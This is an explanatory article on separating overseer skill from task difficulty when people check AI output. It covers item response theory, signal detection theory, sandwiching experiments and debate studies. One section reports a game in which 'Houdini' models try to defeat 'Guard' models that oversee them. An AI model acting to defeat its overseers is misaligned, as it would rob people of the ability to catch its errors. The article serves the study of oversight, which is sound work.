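# Separating overseer skill from task difficulty when measuring human oversight of AI

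## Why a catch rate mixes skill with difficulty

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective oversight in high-risk uses of AI. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) take "effective" to mean that the oversight reliably reduces the risks the system would otherwise bring. Finding out whether a particular group of people achieves this requires measurement.

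A reviewer, or overseer, is a person who checks items, such as AI answers, pieces of code, X-rays or tax returns. The obvious measure of a reviewer's skill is the catch rate (also called the hit rate or sensitivity), which is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. Computing it requires the ground truth, the correct verdict on each item, from a source other than the reviewers being tested. In sandwiching experiments, where non-experts supervise a language model more capable than they are, experts or an answer key supply the ground truth. Even with the ground truth, a catch rate of 88% could mean either that the reviewers are skilled or that the errors were easy to see. If the errors were easy to see, the same reviewers might miss most of the errors made by a system whose mistakes are subtler.

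Exam marks also mix skill with difficulty, and many of the tools for separating the two come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, also accounts for how readily a reviewer flags things, a factor that exam marks mostly leave out.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that put a person's ability and an item's difficulty on one scale and predict success from both. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

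P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, θ (theta) is the reviewer's ability, b is the difficulty of the error, and exp is the exponential function. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, it is 50%, and each further unit in the reviewer's favour multiplies the odds of a catch by about 2.7. Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023), in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, describe the model as a noisy comparison between a person and a question. Statisticians use the same formula to rank players from their match results.

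Now take two reviewers. Reviewer A has ability 0 and checks work whose errors have difficulty −2. The gap is 2, so A catches 88% of them. Reviewer B has ability 1 and checks work whose errors have difficulty 1. The gap is 0, and B catches 50%. A manager who sees only those two figures will prefer A, although B would do better than A on either kind of work:

| | Errors of difficulty −2 | Errors of difficulty 1 |
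|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A (ability 0) | 88% | 27% |
| Reviewer B (ability 1) | 95% | 50% |

The manager sees the top left and bottom right cells. The other two are what a fair comparison needs.

The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at telling strong reviewers from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops that restriction:

F = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of a catch rises with ability. It is a property of the item, unlike d', which measures a reviewer's ability to discriminate and is introduced later. With a = 2, a reviewer one unit above the item's difficulty catches the error 88% of the time, and a reviewer one unit below catches it 12%. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. An error has a high a if everyone who understands the calculation finds it and nobody else does, and a low a if finding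 it depends mainly on whether a reviewer happens to open the right appendix.

The three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky success:

P = g + (1 − g)F

F is the two-parameter formula above, and g (often written c) is the chance that somebody with no relevant ability succeeds anyway. The usual reading is that the person knows the answer with probability F and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability g (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*). On a multiple-choice question with four options, g would be 25% if people guessed blindly, but estimates are often lower. In tests that let the reviewer use an AI, g is the rate at which the AI's output passes with no real help from the person. With g at 25%, a reviewer whose ability matches the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, partly by luck.

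All three models, in their basic forms, assume that one number sums up a person's ability. They also assume what Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, call local independence: once ability is fixed, success on one item carries no information about success on another. Both assumptions are doubtful for review work. If two bugs stem from the same misreading of a specification, a reviewer will tend to catch both or neither. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 safety-benchmark questions and found three broad dimensions rather than one. They studied AI models, not overseers, but one result is relevant to overseers too. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests ranked the models very similarly, while a benchmark that rewards answering harmless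 requests correlated negatively with them. Differences in how readily models refuse, which is not a matter of skill, would produce that pattern.

### Why the separation can fail

The Rasch model uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted catch rate unchanged. No amount of data can distinguish the two versions, which statisticians call an identification problem. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) states the problem for the Rasch model and applies a common fix, requiring the difficulties to sum to zero. In the two-parameter model, multiplying every ability and difficulty by the same positive number and dividing every a value by that number also leaves every probability unchanged.

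Within one set of connected data this is harmless. The zero point is a convention, like sea level on a map, and differences between reviewers come out the same wherever it sits. The trouble starts with two groups of reviewers who share no items. Say that one group checks medical summaries and catches 88% of the errors, while another checks contracts and catches 50%. At least three accounts fit perfectly:

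| Account | Ability, medical group | Ability, contract group | Difficulty, medical errors | Difficulty, contract errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reviewers, harder contracts | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Equal errors, weaker contract reviewers | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Better contract reviewers, much harder contracts | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Each row gives 88% for the first group and 50% for the second. The last row describes reviewers A and B. Collecting ten times as many summaries and contracts would make the comparisons within each group more precise, but it would not improve the comparison between the groups.

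This problem is easy to overlook because software produces estimates anyway. If an analyst fits a model to each group separately and sets the average difficulty to zero both times, the two ability estimates look comparable, but they are comparable only if the medical errors and the contract errors are equally hard on average, which is not known. Setting the average ability to zero in each group instead assumes that the two groups of reviewers are equally able on average. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) describes the general problem that item parameters can absorb any shift in a group's ability unless there are known anchor items or some further structural assumption.

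### Shared items, anchors and random assignment

The most direct remedy is to give everyone the same items. Difficulty is then common to all the scores, and under the Rasch model the difference in log odds between two reviewers equals the difference in their abilities. Ranking people does not require the model. As Chen, Li and colleagues explain, total scores are suitable when everyone answers the same items, but less useful when the items differ. Sharing items is expensive with human reviewers. Running 5,000 questions on 192 language models takes computing time, but asking forty radiologists to read the same thousand films takes a great deal of skilled labour, and ordinary workplaces send most items to only one reviewer. A shared set shows who is better, but if its errors are all obvious, everyone will score well, and the result will be a poor guide to how the same people would handle subtle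 ones.

Anchor items, which several groups judge in addition to their own separate items, require less duplication. Suppose the medical and contract reviewers above also check a small shared set of errors, and the medical group catches 50% of them and the contract group 73%. That is a gap of 1 in log odds, so the contract reviewers are one unit more able. On their own items they trailed by 2 units, so the contract errors must be 3 units harder than the medical ones. Only the last of the three accounts in the table fits this result. Large testing programmes such as the SAT and the GRE use IRT to put different versions of an exam on one scale, and a common way to do this is to include a block of shared questions.

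This comparison is valid only if the anchors are equally hard for both groups. When people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting the same item right, psychometricians call it differential item functioning. The standard concern in education is a reading passage on a subject that one group of pupils happens to know. Similarly, nurses will spot an anchor error in a drug dosage more easily than lawyers will, for reasons that have little to do with reviewing skill. If the anchors in the example were one unit easier for the contract group than for the medical group, the whole apparent advantage in ability would be an artefact. With a dozen anchors, an analyst can look for one that is unusually easy or hard for one group compared with the rest. But a shift that affects all the anchors equally is indistinguishable from a difference in ability, and only outside knowledge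 about the items can rule it out.

Randomly assigning items from a common pool means that no reviewer's items are harder than another's on average, so differences in catch rates reflect differences between the reviewers, plus luck. The measurer doesn't need to estimate difficulty or give any item to more than one reviewer.

How much luck remains depends on how many items each person sees. Chen, Hartline and Zoeter studied this with exams in which each student gets random questions from a larger bank. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 students on 22 questions, then simulated exams in which each student answered 10 of the 22. Grading by plain averages is fair before the questions are drawn but can be quite unfair afterwards. The unluckiest student's expected grade was about 13% away from the grade that the full bank would have given. Grades based on Rasch estimates cut that gap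 to about 1.6%. On the real exam data, the model-based grades also predicted better than averages once each student answered at least seven questions.

The correction works because random draws overlap. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a student gets one question right and one wrong, so the average predicts a 50% chance of success on a third. But everyone who faced the third question got it right, including people who failed the question this student passed, so it is probably easy for this student as well. When the researchers let the pool grow until no two students shared a question, the model-based grades matched the averages and lost their advantage. The estimates require a chain of shared items that links everybody, with both successes and failures along it. A reviewer who catches every error has no finite ability estimate, because a higher number would always fit slightly better.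 These issues matter little when each reviewer has thousands of randomly assigned items, but they matter a lot with ten or twenty, and then it makes sense to use random assignment and a model together.

### The threshold

The catch rate counts only caught errors, so a reviewer who flags every item gets a perfect score. Testers can identify such a reviewer by the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. They can compute it only if the test includes correct items.

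Signal detection theory, in the version most people use, pictures each item as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer's mind. Faulty items produce more on average than sound ones, but both kinds vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags an item when suspicion exceeds a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for recovering both the overlap and the threshold from two observed rates:

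d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It measures discrimination ability, which is how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they flag items. A d' of zero means the reviewer can't tell them apart at all. The second quantity, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative when the reviewer flags items readily and positive when the reviewer wants strong evidence first.

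Consider two more reviewers, judging the same items:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Correct verdicts if half the items are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Reviewer D | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 72.5% |

D catches three quarters of the errors that C lets through, but D is slightly worse than C at telling good work from bad. D catches more errors only because D has a lower threshold for flagging work, and D also flags half of all the sound work. Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is misleading too, because it makes D look clearly worse when the two hardly differ in skill. Whether D's threshold is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, which is determined by the job rather than by D's skill.

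This problem affects IRT as well. If an analyst fits a Rasch model to catches alone, without the sound items, the model will place D more than 1.5 units above C in "ability", a bigger gap than the one between A and B, because it has no separate term for readiness to flag. Models of rater severity, which give each judge a separate term for harshness, deal with a related problem in graded ratings. The simplest protection is to include sound items in the test and score them.

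A catch rate can stay almost unchanged while an overseer's threshold moves substantially, as an experiment with AI overseers shows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or contained one planted error. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the accompanying account of how carefully the assistant had supposedly checked its work. In the condition where the evidence did not identify the restaurant it described, hit rates stayed between 99% and 100% as the account grew more elaborate, but false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60%. The threshold c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while d' went from 2.42 to 2.68 with a dip in between. The researchers calculate that, with half the items faulty, the extra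 suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

A hit rate near 100% here is due in good part to easy errors, because the review that exposed the error was always on the overseer's screen. When a rate is exactly 100%, z is infinite, so d' can be calculated only after a correction. The log-linear correction used here adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total. Estimates of d' near the ceiling therefore depend on the correction, and the rise in false alarms is the more reliable finding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual measures in studies of AI-assisted decisions, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not show whether the system's design has shifted the user's threshold for evidence.

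A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a reviewer's performance across the whole range of thresholds. If the reviewer's discrimination stays fixed and the threshold moves from strict to lax, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise together and trace out the curve. To estimate it, the measurer asks the reviewer to rate suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. A six-point scale gives five possible cut-offs and so five points on the curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it equals the chance that the reviewer would pick out the faulty item from a pair with one faulty and one sound. Under the theory's assumptions, reviewers C and D both have an area of about 0.88 and sit at different points on nearly the same curve.

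According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Ratings can also be used to test this assumption, which plain yes-or-no verdicts cannot do. Equal width is the more doubtful of the two conditions. If the widths differ, d' will change when the threshold changes, even if the overseer's skill hasn't.

Nor does d' remove difficulty. It describes a reviewer on a particular set of items. Let reviewer C keep the same threshold and the same 20% false-alarm rate, and suppose the errors become more obvious, so that C catches 95% of them. Then d' is 2.49. If the errors become subtle and C catches 50%, d' is 0.84. C has not changed at all. Turning the formulas round makes the dependence plain:

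catch rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

Here Φ converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The threshold enters through c. Ability raises d' and difficulty lowers it, so the new measure still has the Rasch model's identification problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, makes a similar distinction in words between how accessible and observable the relevant cues are and how able the person is to notice them.

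Results on sound items can help explain why a catch rate dropped. A change in the threshold for flagging is an unlikely cause if the false-alarm rate on comparable sound items stayed the same, but it is the first cause to suspect if both rates dropped. In the classic example, factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty products as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a change in the inspectors' readiness to flag products, not a loss of ability to tell faulty products from sound ones. Restoring alertness and resetting a threshold require different measures, and a manager who knows only the catch rate cannot tell which to choose.

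### The share of items that are faulty

The mix of faulty and sound items also matters in two ways. The first is that it changes the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct. If 500 of 1,000 items are faulty, reviewer C flags 400 faulty items and 100 sound ones, so 80% of the flags are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are faulty, C flags 40 faulty items and 190 sound ones, so 17% are correct. C's hit rate, false-alarm rate and d' are the same in both batches. Judging reviewers by the share of their flags that are correct therefore partly measures how much of the work they were given was faulty.

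The other is that reviewers adjust. When errors are rare, most suspicions turn out to be groundless, and it pays to demand more evidence. Peh and colleagues make the point for people checking AI-assisted work: the best threshold depends on the share of errors. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and a share p of the items is faulty, the threshold that minimises mistakes is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

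where ln is the natural logarithm. For reviewer C, with d' at 1.68, the best threshold is 0 when half the items are faulty, which is where C already stands. When one item in ten is faulty it is about 1.3. At that setting C would catch 32% of the errors instead of 80%, with false alarms under 2%. C would be making fewer mistakes overall than by staying at the old threshold, and the catch rate would have fallen by more than half with no change in skill or in the difficulty of the errors.

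In the experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed fewer positive cases and raised more false alarms as the share of positives rose. In one study, individual annotators missed more than half of the positives when 10% of the items were positive, and raised false alarms on more than half of the negatives when 90% were positive. Combining more people's judgments did not help in those two conditions, since a vote among annotators who each miss most of the positives will usually miss them too. Because people miss fewer errors when errors are common, a test set in which half the items contain errors will tend to give a higher catch rate than the same reviewers reach in daily work, where errors are rare.

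## Sandwiching: non-experts supervising a language model

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching" to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that have more knowledge or ability than their supervisors. The experiment needs a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability lies between theirs. The less capable group then tries to get reliable work out of the model.

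*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles. The non-experts understand what the task is for but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it, or to check the model's work on it, without help. The model has most of that knowledge but does not use it reliably when simply asked. The experts can do the task properly, but they give the non-experts no help and judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any human specialist, except that here experts can identify their mistakes afterwards.

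In sandwiching, the researchers show that the chosen non-experts do badly alone and that experts do well, which places the task's difficulty somewhere between the two groups' abilities. This is not a direct measure of difficulty, so "hard" means hard for these participants. In the Rasch model, the non-experts' unassisted score reflects the gap between their ability and the difficulty of the questions, and comparing it with their assisted score shows how much the help changed that gap. More knowledgeable participants would find the same questions easier and gain less from the same assistant. An assisted score alone, like any catch rate, therefore does not separate the participants' ability from the difficulty of the questions.

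### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams, from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

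The researchers hired five people for each task, and gave each of them 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The paper reports average accuracy for four of the five people on each task:

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
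| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, participants beat both their own unassisted score and the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues found this encouraging but did not conclude that chatting with a model would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems.

The two expert figures mean different things. For MMLU, 90% is what the benchmark's makers supposed a committee of specialists would score. For QuALITY, 94% is what people scored with no time limit. The QuALITY experts were simply readers with enough time, and the participants counted as non-experts because they had only five minutes, not because they lacked knowledge.

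MMLU was only moderately hard for its participants. Each question had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would match their score of 57%. The model was not clearly better, since it also scored 57% when the researchers simply asked it the questions. It reached 66% only after they gave it five solved examples, had it write 20 separate chains of reasoning for each question, and kept the one an automatic scorer rated highest. The participants could match that without any AI by pooling their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On QuALITY the same kind of vote got only 50% right, well behind the model's 67%, so QuALITY was a much more convincing case of sandwiching.

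### Leaving out the most skilled participants

One person in each group of five did far better than the others without the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Both scores beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results because sandwiching assumes that participants lack something the model can supply. They could not fully rule out cheating, but they judged from their other dealings with the pair that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

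The unassisted average across all five people is (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6% on MMLU and (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7% on QuALITY. Including all five reduces the model's lead over the unassisted participants from 8 points to 3 on MMLU, and from 18 to 10 on QuALITY.

The effect of excluding these two people on the measured benefit of assistance depends on how they scored with the model, and the published averages leave those scores out. If each did exactly as well with the model as without it, including them would reduce the average gain to four fifths of the reported one, from 18 points to about 15 on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY. The exclusion probably inflates the gain somewhat, but there would still be a gain with both people included.

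The two people also show that the difficulty depended more on who the participant was than on whether the participant had the model. Without a correction for guessing, the MMLU questions were about 1.4 Rasch units easier for the trivia specialist than for the other four participants, while the model's help made them about 0.8 units easier for those four. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures are 2.1 and 1.3.

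The exclusion fits the design's logic, but it limits the finding to people for whom the questions were hard. The researchers also used the unassisted scores both to select those people and as the baseline. Luck is a minor worry, since over 100 questions it typically moves one person's score by four or five points, not 27. Still, a screening test on separate questions would have been cleaner. Bowman and colleagues call the selection effect "real but unavoidable" and note that it makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. An employer deciding whether to give such an assistant to a whole team would want to know about those cases.

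### Different questions and revealed answers

The 100 assisted questions and the 100 unassisted ones were separate samples. Participants therefore never met a question twice, but one sample may have been easier than the other. The possible error depends on s, the standard deviation of success rates across questions. For the difference between two samples of 100, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(s₁²/100 + s₂²/100)

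Comparisons with the model involve only one such sample, because the researchers scored the model on the full question sets. The spread is largest if, on every question, either all participants succeed or all fail. Then s = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average accuracy. A more realistic spread might be 30 percentage points, though that figure is an assumption. All the numbers below are in percentage points:

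| Comparison | Gap, MMLU | Gap, QuALITY | Margin if s is 30 points | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with the model vs. alone | 18 | 28 | ±8 | ±13 |
| Participants with the model vs. best model result | 10 | 10 | ±6 | ±8 |
| Best model result vs. participants alone | 8 | 18 | ±6 | ±10 |

The gain from assistance exceeds even the largest margin, so the choice of questions cannot plausibly explain it. The 10-point lead over the model barely exceeds that margin. On MMLU, the model's lead over the unassisted participants lies within the largest margin, and the 3 points that remain when the excluded participant is included lie within both margins. The margins also don't account for the choice of participants, which adds considerable uncertainty when there are only four. The researchers could have cancelled any difference between the samples by having half the participants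 use the model on one sample and the other half use it on the other.

After each question, Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Somebody overseeing a system that knows more than they do would not get this feedback, and would have to judge for themselves when a method had become reliable. The feedback seems to have had little effect on the scores, since accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the questions to the second. Participants also finished all the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones, so anything they had learned would have raised their unassisted scores and made the model look less useful. The order does not remove the bias from the comparison with the model alone, because feedback could only raise the assisted participants' scores.

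### Catching errors or pooling knowledge

Participants may have beaten the model by detecting its mistakes, or by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how much the second strategy could achieve. Suppose participants knew 43% of the MMLU answers, recognised that they knew them, and accepted the model's plain answer, which was right 57% of the time, on everything else. They would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%. They actually scored 75%. The close match is partly luck, because the model is probably weaker on the questions people don't know. But a gain of this size does not require any ability to catch the model's errors. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 77%.

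Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended with a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a replication data set the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that on factual questions people mostly relied on their own knowledge where they had it and deferred to the model where they did not. The evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever the participant's strategy. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage of the human-AI team will shrink as models come to know everything that the participants know.

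### Rating the overseer and the overseen system separately

When an overseer faces an opponent, the opponent's skill is a source of difficulty that researchers can measure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Language models played both parts, so the results are not about human overseers. The researchers collected win rates for the pairings of Guards and Houdinis in a matrix, and computed two ratings for each model, one for its play as Guard (G) and one for its play as Houdini (H). They used the Elo formula from chess:

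P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

This is the Rasch model in other units. Since 10^x equals exp(x ln 10), setting θ = G × ln 10 / 400 and b = H × ln 10 / 400 gives

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The Guard's rating is the ability and the Houdini's rating is the difficulty. One Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points, and a Guard rated that much higher than the Houdini wins 73% of the time.

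Overseer skill can be separated from task difficulty because all the Guards in the matrix face the same opponents, which serve as shared items. The same method would work with human overseers, but each person would have to face many systems many times.

In the debate version of the game, two models (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) reads the transcript and picks a winner. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, judges' ratings rose with the models' general capability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues saw similar patterns on two other question sets and mostly flat ratings for both roles on a fourth. They attribute the flat debater ratings to the adversarial nature of debate, and find the overall pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge can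 cope with very persuasive debaters.

Recchia and colleagues object that the difficulty of the debated questions stayed constant, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. The rating formula has terms for the judge and the debaters but none for the question. Testing each judge on the same questions without a debate would help separate knowledge from skill at weighing arguments. The formula also fits debate imperfectly for the weakest judges. It allows win rates close to zero, but a judge who picks at random wins half the time and so gets the same rating as its opponents instead of a very low one.

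### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Working alone, they got 55% right, barely better than guessing, which established that the questions were hard for them. They then discussed the same questions with a chat assistant, and their accuracy rose to 71%. Because each person answered the same questions both times, the comparison avoids the risk that one sample is easier than another. But the assistant's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

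Each participant had exactly one question on which the assistant's own answer was wrong, so there were 192 wrong answers to catch. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of them (38%). For overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of the correct answers. In a rough signal-detection analysis, these rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a threshold c of about 0.6, which means that participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to overrule the assistant. The 38% overstates how well they caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases the assistant switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the participant got it right by a lucky mistake, already knew the answer, looked it up against the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, 21% of the 192, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together.

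Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. They did better than the others when the assistant was wrong, but not significantly better overall. They also generally moved less towards the assistant's answer, and the researchers detected no change in how closely that movement depended on whether the answer was right. These participants could have got such results just by being more willing to overrule the assistant, without being more skilled, although the researchers saw no corresponding loss on questions the assistant got right.

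In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with an AI's written answers, which were right 75% of the time. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. In a statistical model with separate terms for people and questions, the probability that freelancers gave to the correct answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log odds).

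Ten more people did the research without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the answers, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is small, but the contrast suggests that people who see an AI's answer tend to end up near the AI's own accuracy, whatever their skill. A test that shows people the AI's answers would therefore be a poor way to find the best reviewers.

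Other researchers have measured people, AI and combinations of the two on the same items, which keeps difficulty equal across the comparison. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, or about nine per item. With the forms of AI assistance they tried, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An accuracy score alone would not have shown this decline. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people fact-checking AI output, which they describe as already challenging for humans. As evidence, they report that an AI assistant improved the raters' accuracy, so there was room for improvement. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately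 when it showed only search results and evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose scientific and technical topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. Across five experiments, 507 people took part. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

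A starting score of 41% on a two-option question is worse than guessing, so difficulty alone cannot explain it. By design, about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, which made the wrong option more attractive. Judges who stopped trusting their first answer and guessed at random would average 50%, so about half of the 16-point rise could have come without any ability to tell which debater was right. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which Carro and colleagues had picked as judges weaker than the debating model, each got about 85% of the same questions right.

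Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to people who want software but cannot specify it like a professional. Their system breaks a vague request for a website into a tree of small decisions. The user picks or ranks options at each decision, or replies "don't know" or "don't care", and the system uses the response to revise the rest of the tree. A model then writes a requirements document, which is scored by the share of the user's intended requirements it meets. On 37 test cases with GPT-5 as the writer, the method scored 0.67, against 0.50 for free-form chat.

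Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on the same 37 cases, so differences in difficulty don't bias the comparison. A language model played the non-expert user, with the full list of intended requirements in its instructions, and another language model replaced the expert as judge. The researchers also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as the interaction went on. They report no test of how well this person or the simulated users could write the requirements alone. They assumed that the task was hard for non-experts and assigned the role on that basis, whereas Bowman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues measured how their participants did without help.

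## Planted bugs and the people who review AI-written code

Researchers who plant an error know where it is, so they can check whether a reviewer finds it without needing an answer key. This makes planting useful for open-ended work such as computer programs. But the researchers also control how hard the error is to find. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed Python functions with one planted bug each. Some bugs were standard programming mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages. Others broke an industry convention that reviewers could not learn from the code, such as the rule for when an aircraft is due for maintenance. When four models reviewed the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Researchers could therefore have reported almost any catch rate by choosing which bugs to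 plant.

Planted flaws can still show whether help makes a difference, as long as people face comparable flaws with and without it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes such a test with deliberately flawed summaries. The critiques raised the share of intended flaws that people noticed from 27% to 45%.

### The CriticGPT study

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique ChatGPT's programs. They wanted to help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The models are long out of date, but the study shows how much the results depend on the choice of bugs and human reviewers.

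Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to introduce subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They could run an AI critic while planting a bug, and the researchers asked them to check that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the bug passes this filter with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. If anything, the rule put the AI critics at a disadvantage, since nobody checked that human reviewers missed the bugs.

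Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals. Raters then compared four critiques of a program at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They were given a description of the planted bug and judged whether each critique had pointed it out. Raters agreed with each other more on this question than on vaguer ones, such as whether a critique was comprehensive.

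ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

### What the human baseline means

Everyone reviewed the same bugs, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap between the contractors and the models. But the difficulty of the bugs could still explain why the contractors did badly. After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of the subject (such as a particular Python library), and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

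The order is a judgement, not an estimate, and the reasons are hard to separate. A bug in the use of an obscure library is hard for people who do not know the library but may be easy for those who do. Short reviews could mean that the contractors put in less effort or that they needed to be surer of a doubt before mentioning it. In the study, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug.

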